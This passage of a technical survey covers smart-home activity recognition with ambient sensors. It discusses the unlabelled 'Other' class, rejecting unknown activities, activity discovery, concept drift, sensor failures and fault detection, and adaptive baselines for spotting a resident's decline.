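| Cairo | 77% | 4% | 81% |

These are shares of events, so they don't show how much time went unlabelled.

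The contents of "Other" also differ between homes, because they depend on what each annotator left out. Cairo has no label for cooking or relaxing, which together make up 39% of Aruba's events. Cairo's two residents presumably did both, so those events must be either unlabelled or under another name, such as a meal. A recognizer trained in Cairo could learn that sitting on the sofa is "Other", which would be wrong in Aruba.

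### When most reports are wrong

Suppose a log has 10,000 windows. The resident is taking medicine in 200 of them (2%), and 5,000 (50%) are "Other". A recognizer finds 90% of the medicine windows, which is 180, and mislabels 5% of the "Other" windows as medicine, which is 250. It never confuses medicine with another named activity. The share of its medicine reports that are correct is

180 / (180 + 250) = 42%

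"Other" is 25 times as common as taking medicine, so a recognizer that mislabels 5% of "Other" as taking medicine will make more false reports of it than correct ones. For 90% of those reports to be correct, it could mislabel no more than 0.4% of "Other" this way.

If the researchers drop "Other" from the test, all 250 errors disappear. Precision rises to 100% and the F1 score rises from 57 to 95. The program is the same, though, and a carer would still receive the false reports.

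The same recognizer would also be less reliable in a home with more unlabelled events. If only the unlabelled share changed, to the values in the table, 52% of its medicine reports would be correct in a home like Milan and 32% in one like Cairo. In practice the error rate would change too, because the unlabelled activities differ between homes.

Annotation gaps have the opposite effect, making the recognizer look less accurate than it is. If the resident really was taking medicine in 50 of the 250 apparent errors, the recognizer was right 53% of the time instead of 42%. Nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the apparent errors are missing labels.

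Some researchers remove "Other" from the training data but keep it in the test, according to Bouchabou and colleagues. This at least reveals the errors. But a recognizer that has no "Other" label and can't decline to answer will get every "Other" window wrong, so its accuracy in the invented log can't exceed 50%. If it spread the 5,000 "Other" windows evenly over ten named activities, it would falsely report medicine 500 times, and only 26% of its medicine reports would be correct.

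### The same recognizer with and without "Other"

Researchers can easily leave out unlabelled time when they cut the log at the annotations, but doing so is less natural when a window moves along the whole log. Krishnan and Cook, in *Activity Recognition on Streaming Sensor Data*, developed features for moving windows. They weighted each event by how closely its sensor was related to the last sensor to fire, and added the activity of the previous window as context. Using both gave their best results on logs from real homes.

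Yala, Fergani and Fleury (2015), in *Feature extraction for human activity recognition on streaming data*, extended this work and measured the effect of "Other" directly. They trained a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between activities, first on data without "Other" and then on data with it. They did this in Aruba and in Tulum, the home of a married couple, with four sets of features:

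- a count of events for each sensor
- weights based on how often one sensor fires just before another
- the same weights, based on sensors that fire in the same window
- the last state of each sensor in the window

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the F1 score out of 100.

| Features | Aruba, without "Other" | Aruba, with "Other" | Tulum, without "Other" | Tulum, with "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
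| Event counts | 87.2%, 63.3 | 67.8%, 49.5 | 63.5%, 35.6 | 63.3%, 35.8 |
| Weights from successive events | 87.7%, 65.6 | 64.2%, 47.5 | 64.2%, 39.3 | 63.5%, 36.7 |
| Weights from whole windows | 87.7%, 68.7 | 67.4%, 50.4 | 65.6%, 41.3 | 65.3%, 39.0 |
| Last sensor states | 87.6%, 69.2 | 69.1%, 47.4 | 64.0%, 36.9 | 63.9%, 34.8 |

Including "Other" lowered accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points in Aruba but by less than one point in Tulum. Tulum may have had little unlabelled data, or its "Other" may have been no harder to recognize than the named activities, which were already difficult.

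Including "Other" also affects the choice of features. In Aruba, the last sensor states had the highest F1 without "Other" and the lowest with it. Yala and colleagues still recommend them for data that contains "Other" because they had the highest accuracy. Someone who cared about rare activities would choose features with a higher F1.

### Why a fixed list always produces an answer

A standard classifier divides 100% of the probability among the activities it has learned, even when the resident is doing something else.

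A resident vacuums the bedroom, hallway and kitchen, triggering those three motion sensors but not the fridge sensor. If the recognizer from the first naive Bayes example knows only sleeping and cooking, it gives cooking a probability of 57% and sleeping 43%. If the resident also opens the fridge to wipe the shelves, cooking rises to 99%. This means only that the readings fit cooking far better than sleeping, and they may still fit cooking poorly.

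Liu and colleagues criticize recognizers that always make a prediction, however ambiguous the signal. But LastAct has no "Other" label either. It treats unlabelled events as context for the next activity, so in use it would have to assign one of its named activities to a window that ended with vacuuming.

Adding an "Other" class helps if the new home's leftover time resembles the old home's. Dahmen and colleagues make the class easier to learn by splitting it into clusters of about the same size as an average activity. In the invented log, ten named activities sharing the other 5,000 windows would average 500 each, so the 5,000 "Other" windows would be split into ten clusters. The recognizer learns to tell the clusters apart, and the program then relabels them all "Other". Walking down a hallway and doing a jigsaw no longer have to fit one pattern. However, the clusters still come from the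 training homes, and vacuuming may not resemble any cluster.

### Declining to answer

Open-set recognition means recognizing known activities while rejecting unknown ones. The easiest method is a confidence threshold, where the program gives no label unless the top probability exceeds, say, 70%. That threshold would reject the vacuuming at 57% but accept it at 99%, once the fridge had opened.

Another method rejects windows that are far from every known example. Fahad, Khan and Rajarajan (2015), in *Activity recognition in smart homes with self verification of assignments*, apply it to ambient sensors:

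1. They count how often each sensor fired during an activity and rescale the counts to between 0 and 1.
2. They divide the training examples of each activity into groups of similar examples. Meals at the table and meals on the sofa, for instance, could form separate groups, because their average might resemble neither.
3. A support vector machine gives the new example a label.
4. The program measures how far the example is from the groups for that label, compared with the distances of the training examples. It sends doubtful cases to a human operator.

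They report better results than earlier methods on nine public home datasets. But they split the data at the annotated boundaries and aimed to catch mistakes in labelling the usual activities, so the results are only indirect evidence about unlisted activities.

Measuring a reading's distance from the known activities can catch some cases that a confidence threshold misses. Under the naive Bayes model, all four sensors fire in only 3% of cooking windows and almost never during sleep, so the combination is unusual for both activities. A strict program would therefore reject the vacuuming. It would also reject the original invented breakfast, which triggered the same four sensors, because no rule can separate two activities that produce the same readings.

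A program can also use a separate detector to classify activities as new or known, as in *Self-supervised New Activity Detection in Sensor-based Smart Environments*. The recognizer then labels only the known ones. Detectors designed for rare events may not suit this task, because "Other" can be half of the data and much of it is ordinary movement. Dahmen and colleagues, who were looking for security threats, found that flagging the most unusual 0.1% of the data worked well.

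*Hi-OSCAR* (2025), which addresses activity recognition in general, arranges known activities in a hierarchy and places an unknown one near the closest group. This gives more information than just rejecting the unknown activity. If it worked in a home, it might report an unfamiliar kitchen activity instead of choosing between cooking and washing up. Chen and Nugent's ontology similarly reported "making a drink" until it had evidence of tea.

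Every method has to trade missed activities against false reports. If a threshold removed 80% of the false medicine reports in the earlier example and 20% of the correct ones, 144 correct and 50 false reports would remain. Medicine reports would then be correct 74% of the time instead of 42%, but the recognizer would find only 72% of the medicine windows instead of 90%.

### Whether confidence falls in a new home

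Rejection would be especially useful in a new home if the recognizer became less confident whenever it was wrong. An installer could then notice a problem without collecting labels. Researchers have barely tested this with ambient sensors. Fahad and colleagues' method doesn't answer the question, because it uses a list of numbers, one for each sensor installed in a home, and the list would be different in another home.

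The dining-table example gives a reason for doubt. The source recognizer assigns eating a probability of 80% when the table sensor fires and 60% when it doesn't, so it always predicts "eating". Its accuracy in each home is therefore the share of windows in which the resident is eating, but its average confidence depends only on how often the sensor fires.

| Home | Average confidence | Accuracy |
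|---|---|---|
| Source home | 75.0% | 75% |
| More desk work | 73.0% | 25% |
| More desk work, meals on the sofa | 69.5% | 25% |
| Meals on the sofa only | 64.5% | 75% |

In the home with more desk work, accuracy falls by 50 points but confidence falls by only 2. Confidence is lowest in a different home, where the recognizer is right as often as before. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the recognizer would answer only when the sensor fired, and in that second home it would be right 33% of the time instead of 75%.

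Rejecting windows by their distance from the training data could discard activities the recognizer knows and keep ones it gets wrong. A change of layout or sensor density can make every window look unfamiliar, including those from ordinary cooking and sleeping, and a program that rejected them all would avoid mislabelling them but recognize nothing. A change of habit can leave the readings looking familiar even though the activity is different, since someone working at the table triggers the same sensor as someone eating there.

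The question also matters for methods that train on their own most confident labels, such as XLearn, because any labels that were confident but wrong would become training data.

Researchers working on wearable devices have left activities out of training one at a time to test whether a recognizer rejects them. The same design would work in homes, but the wearable results can't replace tests there, because a wristband records movement throughout an unfamiliar activity, while an ambient sensor may record nothing at all.

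A proper leave-one-home-out test would also leave one activity out of training and set the rejection threshold, like the other settings, in the source homes. Researchers would report how much of the target home's log the recognizer labelled, how accurate those labels were, and how often it rejected the activity it had never learned. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a recognizer could score well by labelling only the most obvious periods, such as when the resident is asleep, and rejecting everything else.

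### Finding activities in the unlabelled log

A program can search unlabelled time for patterns instead of rejecting it. Rashidi, Cook and Holder took this approach because the usual activity lists are based on the assumption that everyone does most or all of the standard activities. Their program searched the log for frequent patterns, grouped similar ones, and used a hidden Markov model to recognize the groups when they occurred again.

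Cook, Krishnan and Rashidi, in *Activity Discovery and Activity Recognition*, combined discovery with an ordinary recognizer. They looked for patterns in the data that fell outside the predefined activities and divided that data into classes a recognizer could learn. This also improved recognition on CASAS data, possibly because a recognizer with a separate class for walking down the hallway is less likely to mistake it for another activity.

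*Discovering Human Activities from Binary Data in Smart Homes* presents a later method, which looks for sequences that repeat within a day and then for those that recur on different days. The resulting clusters get names only at the end, so the method needs no labelled training data.

DISCOVER, which first appeared in 2025, replaces the search for exact sequences with a neural network:

1. It cuts the continuous log into windows of 20 events and trains on a tenth of them.
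2. It hides 15% of the events in each window and trains a language model, BERT, to fill them in. The model learns from this which events usually occur together.
3. It finds the 20 most similar windows for each window and trains the model to put them in the same cluster. A second part of the training objective discourages clusters of very different sizes.
4. People watch the five most typical windows from each cluster as a replay on the floor plan, and choose a name for each.
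5. Every window in the cluster gets the name that its typical windows received.

The network learns separately in each home, so it doesn't pick up another resident's habits. Karpekov and colleagues used 20 clusters for each of Milan, Aruba and Cairo, which left only 100 windows to label per home. Using the same kind of furniture can also get different labels in different homes. Sitting in the office armchair is labelled as relaxing in Milan, where that chair has the best view of the television, and as work in Aruba.

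Two people named each window, drawn from a group of fifteen with no experience of ambient sensor data. Karpekov and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.85 to 0.89 for two people naming the same window and 0.60 to 0.63 for all ten names given within a cluster. The cluster figure rose to 0.76 to 0.81 when names such as "movement near fridge" counted as "movement in kitchen". These windows were the most typical in their clusters, so agreement on the others would probably be lower.

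The clusters also give a rough idea of what the unlabelled events contain. In Aruba, 53% of events had no annotation, but only 14% of windows fell into clusters that people named "motion through house". Even if all of those windows were unannotated, at least another 39% of the log was unannotated and fell into clusters with more specific names, such as sitting on the couch or moving around the kitchen. Much of "Other" must therefore produce sensor data that resembles a named activity, which makes it hard to reject.

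Karpekov and colleagues also compared the clusters with the original CASAS annotations. Weighted F1 was 82 in Milan, 90 in Aruba and 85 in Cairo, in each case either better than the best supervised recognizer or within 3 points of it. They describe this as matching supervised methods with 0.01% of the labels. But for this comparison they named each cluster after its most common CASAS label, not after the names from the 15 people. The test therefore doesn't show that a few labels per cluster would give the same result, though they might well. The published scores also contain a mistake, because a second table lists DISCOVER's scores as 79, 93 and 82, the same figures that the first table lists for DeepCASAS.

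Weighted F1 also hides failures on rare activities. Twenty clusters of similar size would each hold about 5% of the windows, while taking medicine accounts for 0.13% of events in Milan. Taking medicine can't be the most common activity in a cluster that large, so it never appears in the output.

In Milan, people named one cluster, containing 13% of the windows, "movement near medicine cabinet". That is a hundred times the annotated share for taking medicine. The cabinet is in the kitchen, and the CASAS label for the cluster is cooking, so the name probably identifies where the resident was but not what they were doing there. Bouchabou and colleagues suggest that a program could select unlabelled sequences and ask the user to name them. The resident would know what happened at the cabinet, whereas the 15 people watching the replay could see only which sensors had fired.

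## How a recognizer decays in the home it was built for

A resident who names clusters of sensor events in March can only describe their life at that time. By November, the resident may have retired, moved the armchair and let a sensor's battery run out. A recognizer trained on the March data then has some of the same problems as one brought in from another home.

Concept drift is a change over time in how sensor data relate to activities within one home. Bouchabou and colleagues call it temporal drift, because training data cover a resident's activities only at the time of recording. In the earlier notation, P(y | x) depends on the date, so the same home is the source in March and the target in November.

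The floor plan, sensor names and activity definitions mostly stay the same, so matching sensors and translating labels help little. The resident's habits and the condition of the equipment do change. Splitting a log by days tests for some of this drift, but only over the weeks the log covers.

### Changed routines, seasons and faults

A change of routine usually affects several sensors. After someone retires, the front door opens less often on weekday mornings, and the kitchen and living-room sensors fire during hours when they used to be inactive. Illness can change the sensor data within a day, with more time in bed and fewer kitchen events, or over months, with fewer trips around the home.

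Seasons and holidays also change what many sensors record, but these changes reverse and may return a year later. A resident may get up earlier in summer or spend a week away at Christmas. The season can affect the sensors directly too. *A Systematic Survey on Sensor Failure Detection and Fault-Tolerance* (ElHady and Provost, 2018) mentions motion detectors set off by sunlight, and the sun's angle through a window changes over the year.

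A recognizer needs data from more than one winter to tell a winter habit from a lasting change. The logs from the usual test homes (Aruba, Milan and Cairo) each cover less than a year, so experiments on them can't show whether a pattern returns every year.

A fault often affects one sensor while its neighbours keep working. ElHady and Provost distinguish fail-stop failures, in which the sensor stops responding, from failures in which it still responds but its readings are wrong. A dead battery causes a fail-stop failure. Readings can be wrong because the sensor is stuck in one state, hidden behind a curtain, or attached to furniture that has been moved.

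| Cause | Typical change in the log | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement or a new job | Weekday events shift between rooms and hours | Starts within days and lasts |
| Illness | More time in bed, or more bathroom visits | Sudden, or over months |
| Season | Many habits shift in time or place | Gradual, and may return next year |
| Holiday away | Motion and door sensors go quiet together | Begins and ends on definite dates |
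| Dead battery | One sensor sends nothing | Sudden, until someone replaces it |
| Stuck sensor | One sensor stays in the same state | Sudden, until repair |
| Moved or knocked sensor | One sensor fires along with different neighbours, or misses events | Sudden, until someone puts it back |

These patterns can overlap. If the computer that collects the data fails, every sensor goes quiet, just as during a holiday.

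### A silent bathroom sensor

Suppose someone who lives alone uses the bathroom six times a day. The table shows one visit before the bathroom sensor's battery dies and a similar visit afterwards.

| Time | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| 07:02:10 | hallway motion ON | hallway motion ON |
| 07:02:14 | bathroom motion ON | no event |
| 07:08:35 | hallway motion ON | hallway motion ON |

The resident did the same thing on both mornings, but the daily count of bathroom visits fell from six to zero on Wednesday. A carer who sees only the daily totals would conclude that the resident no longer uses the bathroom. The recognizer may also label the missing six minutes as another activity, such as "sleeping", in which case one dead battery changes the totals for two activities.

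When a sensor goes completely silent, a fault is at least the more likely explanation. Suppose the sensor has a 1 in 365 chance of failing on any day, and a resident who is at home makes no visit to the sensor's area on 1 day in 10,000. On the first silent day, a failure is about 27 times as likely as a day without visits. The two hallway events on either side of a six-minute gap make a failure even more likely.

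A partial drop in a sensor's count is harder to interpret. If a knocked bathroom sensor misses two of the six visits, the log shows four, as it would if the resident went less often. The hallway sensor can help distinguish the two cases, because trips through the hallway become rarer only if the resident is going less often. But if the hallway also leads to the kitchen and the front door, a change in bathroom trips may be hard to detect among the others.

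### How often home sensors fail

Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues installed more than 1,200 sensors in over 20 homes. Their paper, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments* (2011), analyses failures in four of those homes over the first seven months of 2011. It measures lost data in sensor-days, so ten sensors that are down for two days count as 20. The table adds up the figures for the four homes.

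| Cause | Sensor-days lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A whole group of sensors went down, for example with its wireless bridge or software | 9,780 | 53% |
| The home's central computer went down | 5,735 | 31% |
| Someone or something unplugged a sensor | 1,023 | 6% |
| Dead battery | 637 | 3% |
| Internet connection down | 535 | 3% |
| Wireless link lost | 533 | 3% |
| Power outage | 110 | 1% |

The four homes had about 470 sensors. If all of them were in place for the whole period, failures caused the loss of roughly 18% of the possible data. A hard-drive failure in one home accounts for nearly a third of that loss. During another period, with over 500 sensors running in about half a dozen homes, only one day in several months passed without a failure.

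Dead batteries caused little of the loss. Most of it came from failures that stopped many sensors at once, which are easier to notice than the failure of one bathroom sensor. But the method could miss many single-sensor faults, because it counted a motion sensor as down only after 36 hours without an event and ignored sensors that kept sending misleading data. Hnat and colleagues report that guests, cleaners and other non-residents knocked many sensors out of place.

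A fixed 36-hour limit on silence doesn't suit every room. If the resident's six daily bathroom visits came at random times, a working sensor there would stay silent for a given 36 hours only about 0.01% of the time. A working sensor in a spare room could easily be silent for a week.

The equipment is now 15 years old, so current failure rates may be lower. But these homes had a research team watching them, and failures lasted longer after 8 April, when the team turned to other work and stopped using a wall display of faults. Even before that, repairs in volunteers' homes sometimes had to wait several weeks for a visit.

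### Recognition with sensors missing or moved

Losing a few sensors may barely affect average accuracy. ElHady and Provost describe a test of Idea, a system by Kodeswaran and colleagues, on logs from van Kasteren and CASAS homes. The researchers simulated sensor failures by deleting all events from the chosen sensors. Accuracy fell by about 0.5% on average with one sensor missing, 1% with three and 3% with seven.

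Idea relies on several sensors covering each activity, so losing one sensor often has little effect. Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a whole activity. The earlier ten-hour log has 540 minutes of sleep, 40 of cooking and 20 in the bathroom. If a perfect recognizer loses the bathroom sensor and labels those 20 minutes "sleeping", its accuracy falls only to 97%, but its macro F1 falls from 1 to 0.66.

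Kapitanova and co-workers developed a way to deal with sensors that still send data but send the wrong data. Their 2012 system, SMART, works as follows:

1. It trains one recognizer on all the sensors, then another for each sensor with that sensor's data left out.
2. In use, it runs these recognizers side by side. If the kitchen sensor gets stuck, the recognizer trained without it is unaffected, while the others start to behave differently.
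3. It identifies the faulty sensor from these differences and switches to recognizers trained to work without it.

The researchers imitated a stuck sensor by setting its value permanently to 1, and a moved sensor by replacing its data with data from a sensor at the new location. ElHady and Provost report that SMART identified such failures with 85% accuracy and improved activity recognition by 15% when a sensor had failed.

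The test covered only preparing breakfast, lunch and dinner, so it provides little evidence about sleep or bathroom use. SMART also assumes that one sensor fails at a time, but the losses in the four homes mostly came from groups of sensors. SMART would need 40 recognizers in a home with Aruba's 39 sensors.

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) instead trains a single small model to predict each sensor's data from the others. During training, the program hides everything one sensor recorded in a short stretch of the log, and the model fills it in. In use, a large gap between the prediction and the actual data suggests a fault. The program then ignores that sensor and keeps checking the rest for faults.

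Borhani and colleagues' method needs no activity labels and can handle several faults at once. On five public datasets, it improved the F1 score for locating a single faulty sensor by 7.6% to 25% over three earlier methods. With up to five simultaneous faults, the improvements were 17.6% and 35.4% over the two methods that could handle them. It also runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer small enough to leave in a home.

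### When a rule supplies the fault labels

Testing fault detectors is difficult because sensor logs rarely show which sensors were faulty. In 2018, ElHady and Provost knew of no public dataset with such labels. Researchers can add artificial faults, as Kapitanova and co-workers did, or write a rule that labels suspicious parts of a real log. But a model can score well on the rule's labels just by learning the rule.

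Saydirasulov, Buriboev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis*, measured this effect in ten CASAS homes. They cut the logs into 45,969 stretches of 50 events. One rule labelled a stretch "sensor degradation" if a sensor fired repeatedly at intervals of about two seconds. Another labelled motion as a conflict if it occurred while the resident was annotated as away from home. They then ran a leave-one-home-out test.

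The model's inputs included general counts, such as events per room, and counts that matched the rules, such as the number of two-second bursts. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 with and without the matching counts. The macro average includes normal stretches.

| Training | Macro F1 | Sensor degradation | Motion while away |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counts that match the rules | 93.6 | 97.8 | 93.5 |
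| Without those counts | 38.3 | 27.4 | 10.9 |
| With the counts, but shuffled labels | 26.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Removing the matching counts lowered the score in every home, by 30 to 67 points, and left the model only 12 points better than with shuffled labels. A program that always answered "normal" would score about 27. Two other types of model showed the same pattern. The high score therefore came from recovering the rules, and because the rules were the same in all ten homes, testing on a held-out home can't reveal this problem.

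The rules may not identify real faults, so the low score doesn't show that faults are undetectable. The rules label nearly a third of all stretches as sensor degradation, and a pet or a wrong annotation could explain motion while the resident is away. Saydirasulov and colleagues conclude that these labels are unsuitable for measuring fault detection.

Activity labels could have a similar weakness. Suppose an annotator marks bathroom use only where the bathroom sensor fired. When the sensor's battery dies, the annotator has no events to label, so a recognizer that reports no visits gets a perfect score for that period.

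### Building a recognizer from the home's own log

Hiremath and Plötz (2024), in *Maintenance Required*, avoid transfer between homes altogether. They build a recognizer in each home from its own data, with a few labels from the resident, and then keep updating it:

1. In the cold phase, which lasts two weeks, the program only collects data. It cuts the log into windows of 20 events, converts them to numbers with a BERT model, and groups similar ones. Each group represents a pattern of movement, called an action unit.
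2. In the warm phase, also two weeks, it looks for sequences of at least two action units that occur at least five times. It asks the resident what some of these sequences were, and keeps those that consistently belong to one activity.
3. In the hot phase, from week five, it reports an activity whenever one of the known sequences occurs.
4. Every two weeks, it searches the longer log for new sequences and asks for a few more labels. It also trains a neural network, first on unlabelled data and then on the activities it has already detected. The network fills in stretches that the sequences missed, such as the beginning or end of a meal.

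Success here means the percentage of an activity's action units that the program found. The percentages in the next table are calculated from the averages that Hiremath and Plötz report. The last test covers weeks nine and ten in Aruba and Milan, and weeks seven and eight in Cairo.

| Home and activity | First model, weeks 5–6 | First model, last test | Updated model, last test |
|---|---|---|---|
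| Aruba, meal preparation | 55% | 47% | 62% |
| Aruba, relaxing | 74% | 60% | 63% |
| Aruba, sleeping | 73% | 58% | 79% |
| Aruba, working | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Milan, kitchen activity | 85% | 3% | 23% |
| Milan, reading | 77% | 1% | 43% |
| Milan, sleeping | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| Cairo, eating | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| Cairo, sleeping | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cairo, working | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Updating helped in every row except "working" in Aruba, where the first model already found every instance. The approach worked reasonably well in Aruba but missed most of the activity in Milan and Cairo. As with transferred recognizers, good results in Aruba don't reliably predict results in other homes.

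In Aruba, the first model detected a smaller share of the meals, relaxing and sleep in the last test than in weeks five and six. This could be drift, or the later weeks could have been harder to classify. Comparing two models on the same weeks removes the difference in difficulty, but the updated model had also trained on twice as much data. Researchers could isolate the effect of a model's age by comparing one trained on weeks one to four with one trained on weeks five to eight.

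Milan's first model detected 85% of kitchen activity in weeks five and six, but only 1% in the following two weeks. The annotated kitchen activities lasted almost as long as before, so the resident was still using the kitchen. The share of reading that the model detected fell from 77% to 1% at the same time. This sudden drop suggests that the model depended on very specific sequences of movement, although the resident's habits may also have changed. Hiremath and Plötz attribute some of the difficulty in Milan to the pet.

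The measure doesn't count false reports, so a program that labelled the entire log "sleeping" would score 100% for sleep. The updates also treat earlier detections as correct, so mistakes can persist. In Milan, the program initially classified meditation as work, so the later updates had no detections of meditation to use.

The resident also has to wait four weeks for the first results. *A user-guided personalization methodology to facilitate new smart home occupancy* (Ali, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to avoid this wait by interviewing residents about their routines and simulating sensor data from the answers. Five people tested the system in a university's smart-home laboratory. The method could provide a model on the day someone moves in, but the model would still need updates as the routines changed.

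### Adapting without hiding a decline

Updating a system that is supposed to detect declining health involves a trade-off. If the system adapts to every change, it may treat a decline as normal, but if it never adapts, it will keep raising alarms about harmless changes.

Suppose a resident cooks for 60 minutes a day, and the system raises an alarm whenever the day's cooking is at least 15 minutes below a baseline *b*. After a day with *x* minutes of cooking, it updates the baseline:

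new *b* = *b* + α(*x* − *b*)

A larger α makes the baseline adapt faster. If cooking time declines by 0.2 minutes a day, the gap between the baseline and the actual time levels off at 0.2/α minutes, which is 2 minutes when α = 0.1. After 180 days, the resident is cooking for only 24 minutes a day, but the system has raised no alarm.

Now suppose a relative starts bringing lunch, and cooking time drops immediately from 60 to 40 minutes without any decline in health. The table compares the two cases, ignoring ordinary day-to-day variation.

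| Baseline | First alarm during the slow decline | Days of alarms after the harmless drop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | Day 75 | Every day |
| Slow to adapt (α = 0.01) | Day 138 | 29 |
| Quick to adapt (α = 0.1) | Never | 3 |

Changing α only reduces one error by increasing the other. Separating the recognizer from the record of the resident's habits helps more. If the resident switches from the stove to the microwave, the recognizer should learn what cooking now looks like in the sensor data, but the system should keep its record of how much the resident used to cook. In the earlier notation, the system updates P(x | y) but keeps the old P(y) for comparison.

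An unlabelled log isn't always enough to separate these two quantities, as the dining-table example showed, so the resident has to supply some labels. Relying on these labels is a weakness in a system meant to detect cognitive decline, because a resident with memory problems may not remember what they were doing.

An update can also make behaviour appear to change. In Aruba's last test, the first model detected 58% of sleep and the updated one detected 79%. Switching to the updated model would immediately raise recorded sleep by about a third. To avoid this, the system could rerun the old log through the new model before comparing the two periods, although the new model may fit the old habits less well.

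Change-point detection looks for a date when the pattern in the data changed. Hiremath and Plötz describe its use for finding the boundaries between activities, but it can also be applied to daily totals. Suppose a resident makes 14 night-time bathroom visits in one fortnight and 28 in the next. The method compares a constant rate of 1.5 visits a night with a change from 1 to 2. If visits follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the observed totals are about 11 times as probable with the change as without it.

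That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because a model with two rates can always fit at least as well as a model with one. False alarms also become more likely when a system monitors many measures. If each of 20 independent measures has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 18% of days. Even a correct detection doesn't identify the cause, which could be an illness, new medication, a guest or a sensor that now also covers the hallway.

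Some methods therefore try to separate faults from changes in behaviour. One, by Monekosso and Remagnino, learns how sensors normally vary together, but ElHady and Provost found no quantitative evaluation of how well it detects faults. Another, by Marhic and co-workers, first checks whether different sensors indicate the same activity, then compares the resident's behaviour with a model of normal behaviour. It assumes at least three different kinds of sensor for each activity, and the tests included a camera and an accelerometer.

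*The Lifespan of Human Activity Recognition Systems for Smart Homes* (2023) treats assessing routines as a separate component from building and updating the recognizer. Hiremath and Plötz leave this assessment as the next step for their system, so their results don't show whether the system would detect a decline.

Fault detection can hide a resident's decline too. Suppose a resident still goes into the bathroom but has stopped showering. The humidity sensor no longer registers hot water, while the motion sensor fires as before. A program like *Tureis* could wrongly classify the humidity sensor as broken and ignore its data from then on. A carer could run the shower for a few minutes to see whether the sensor responds.
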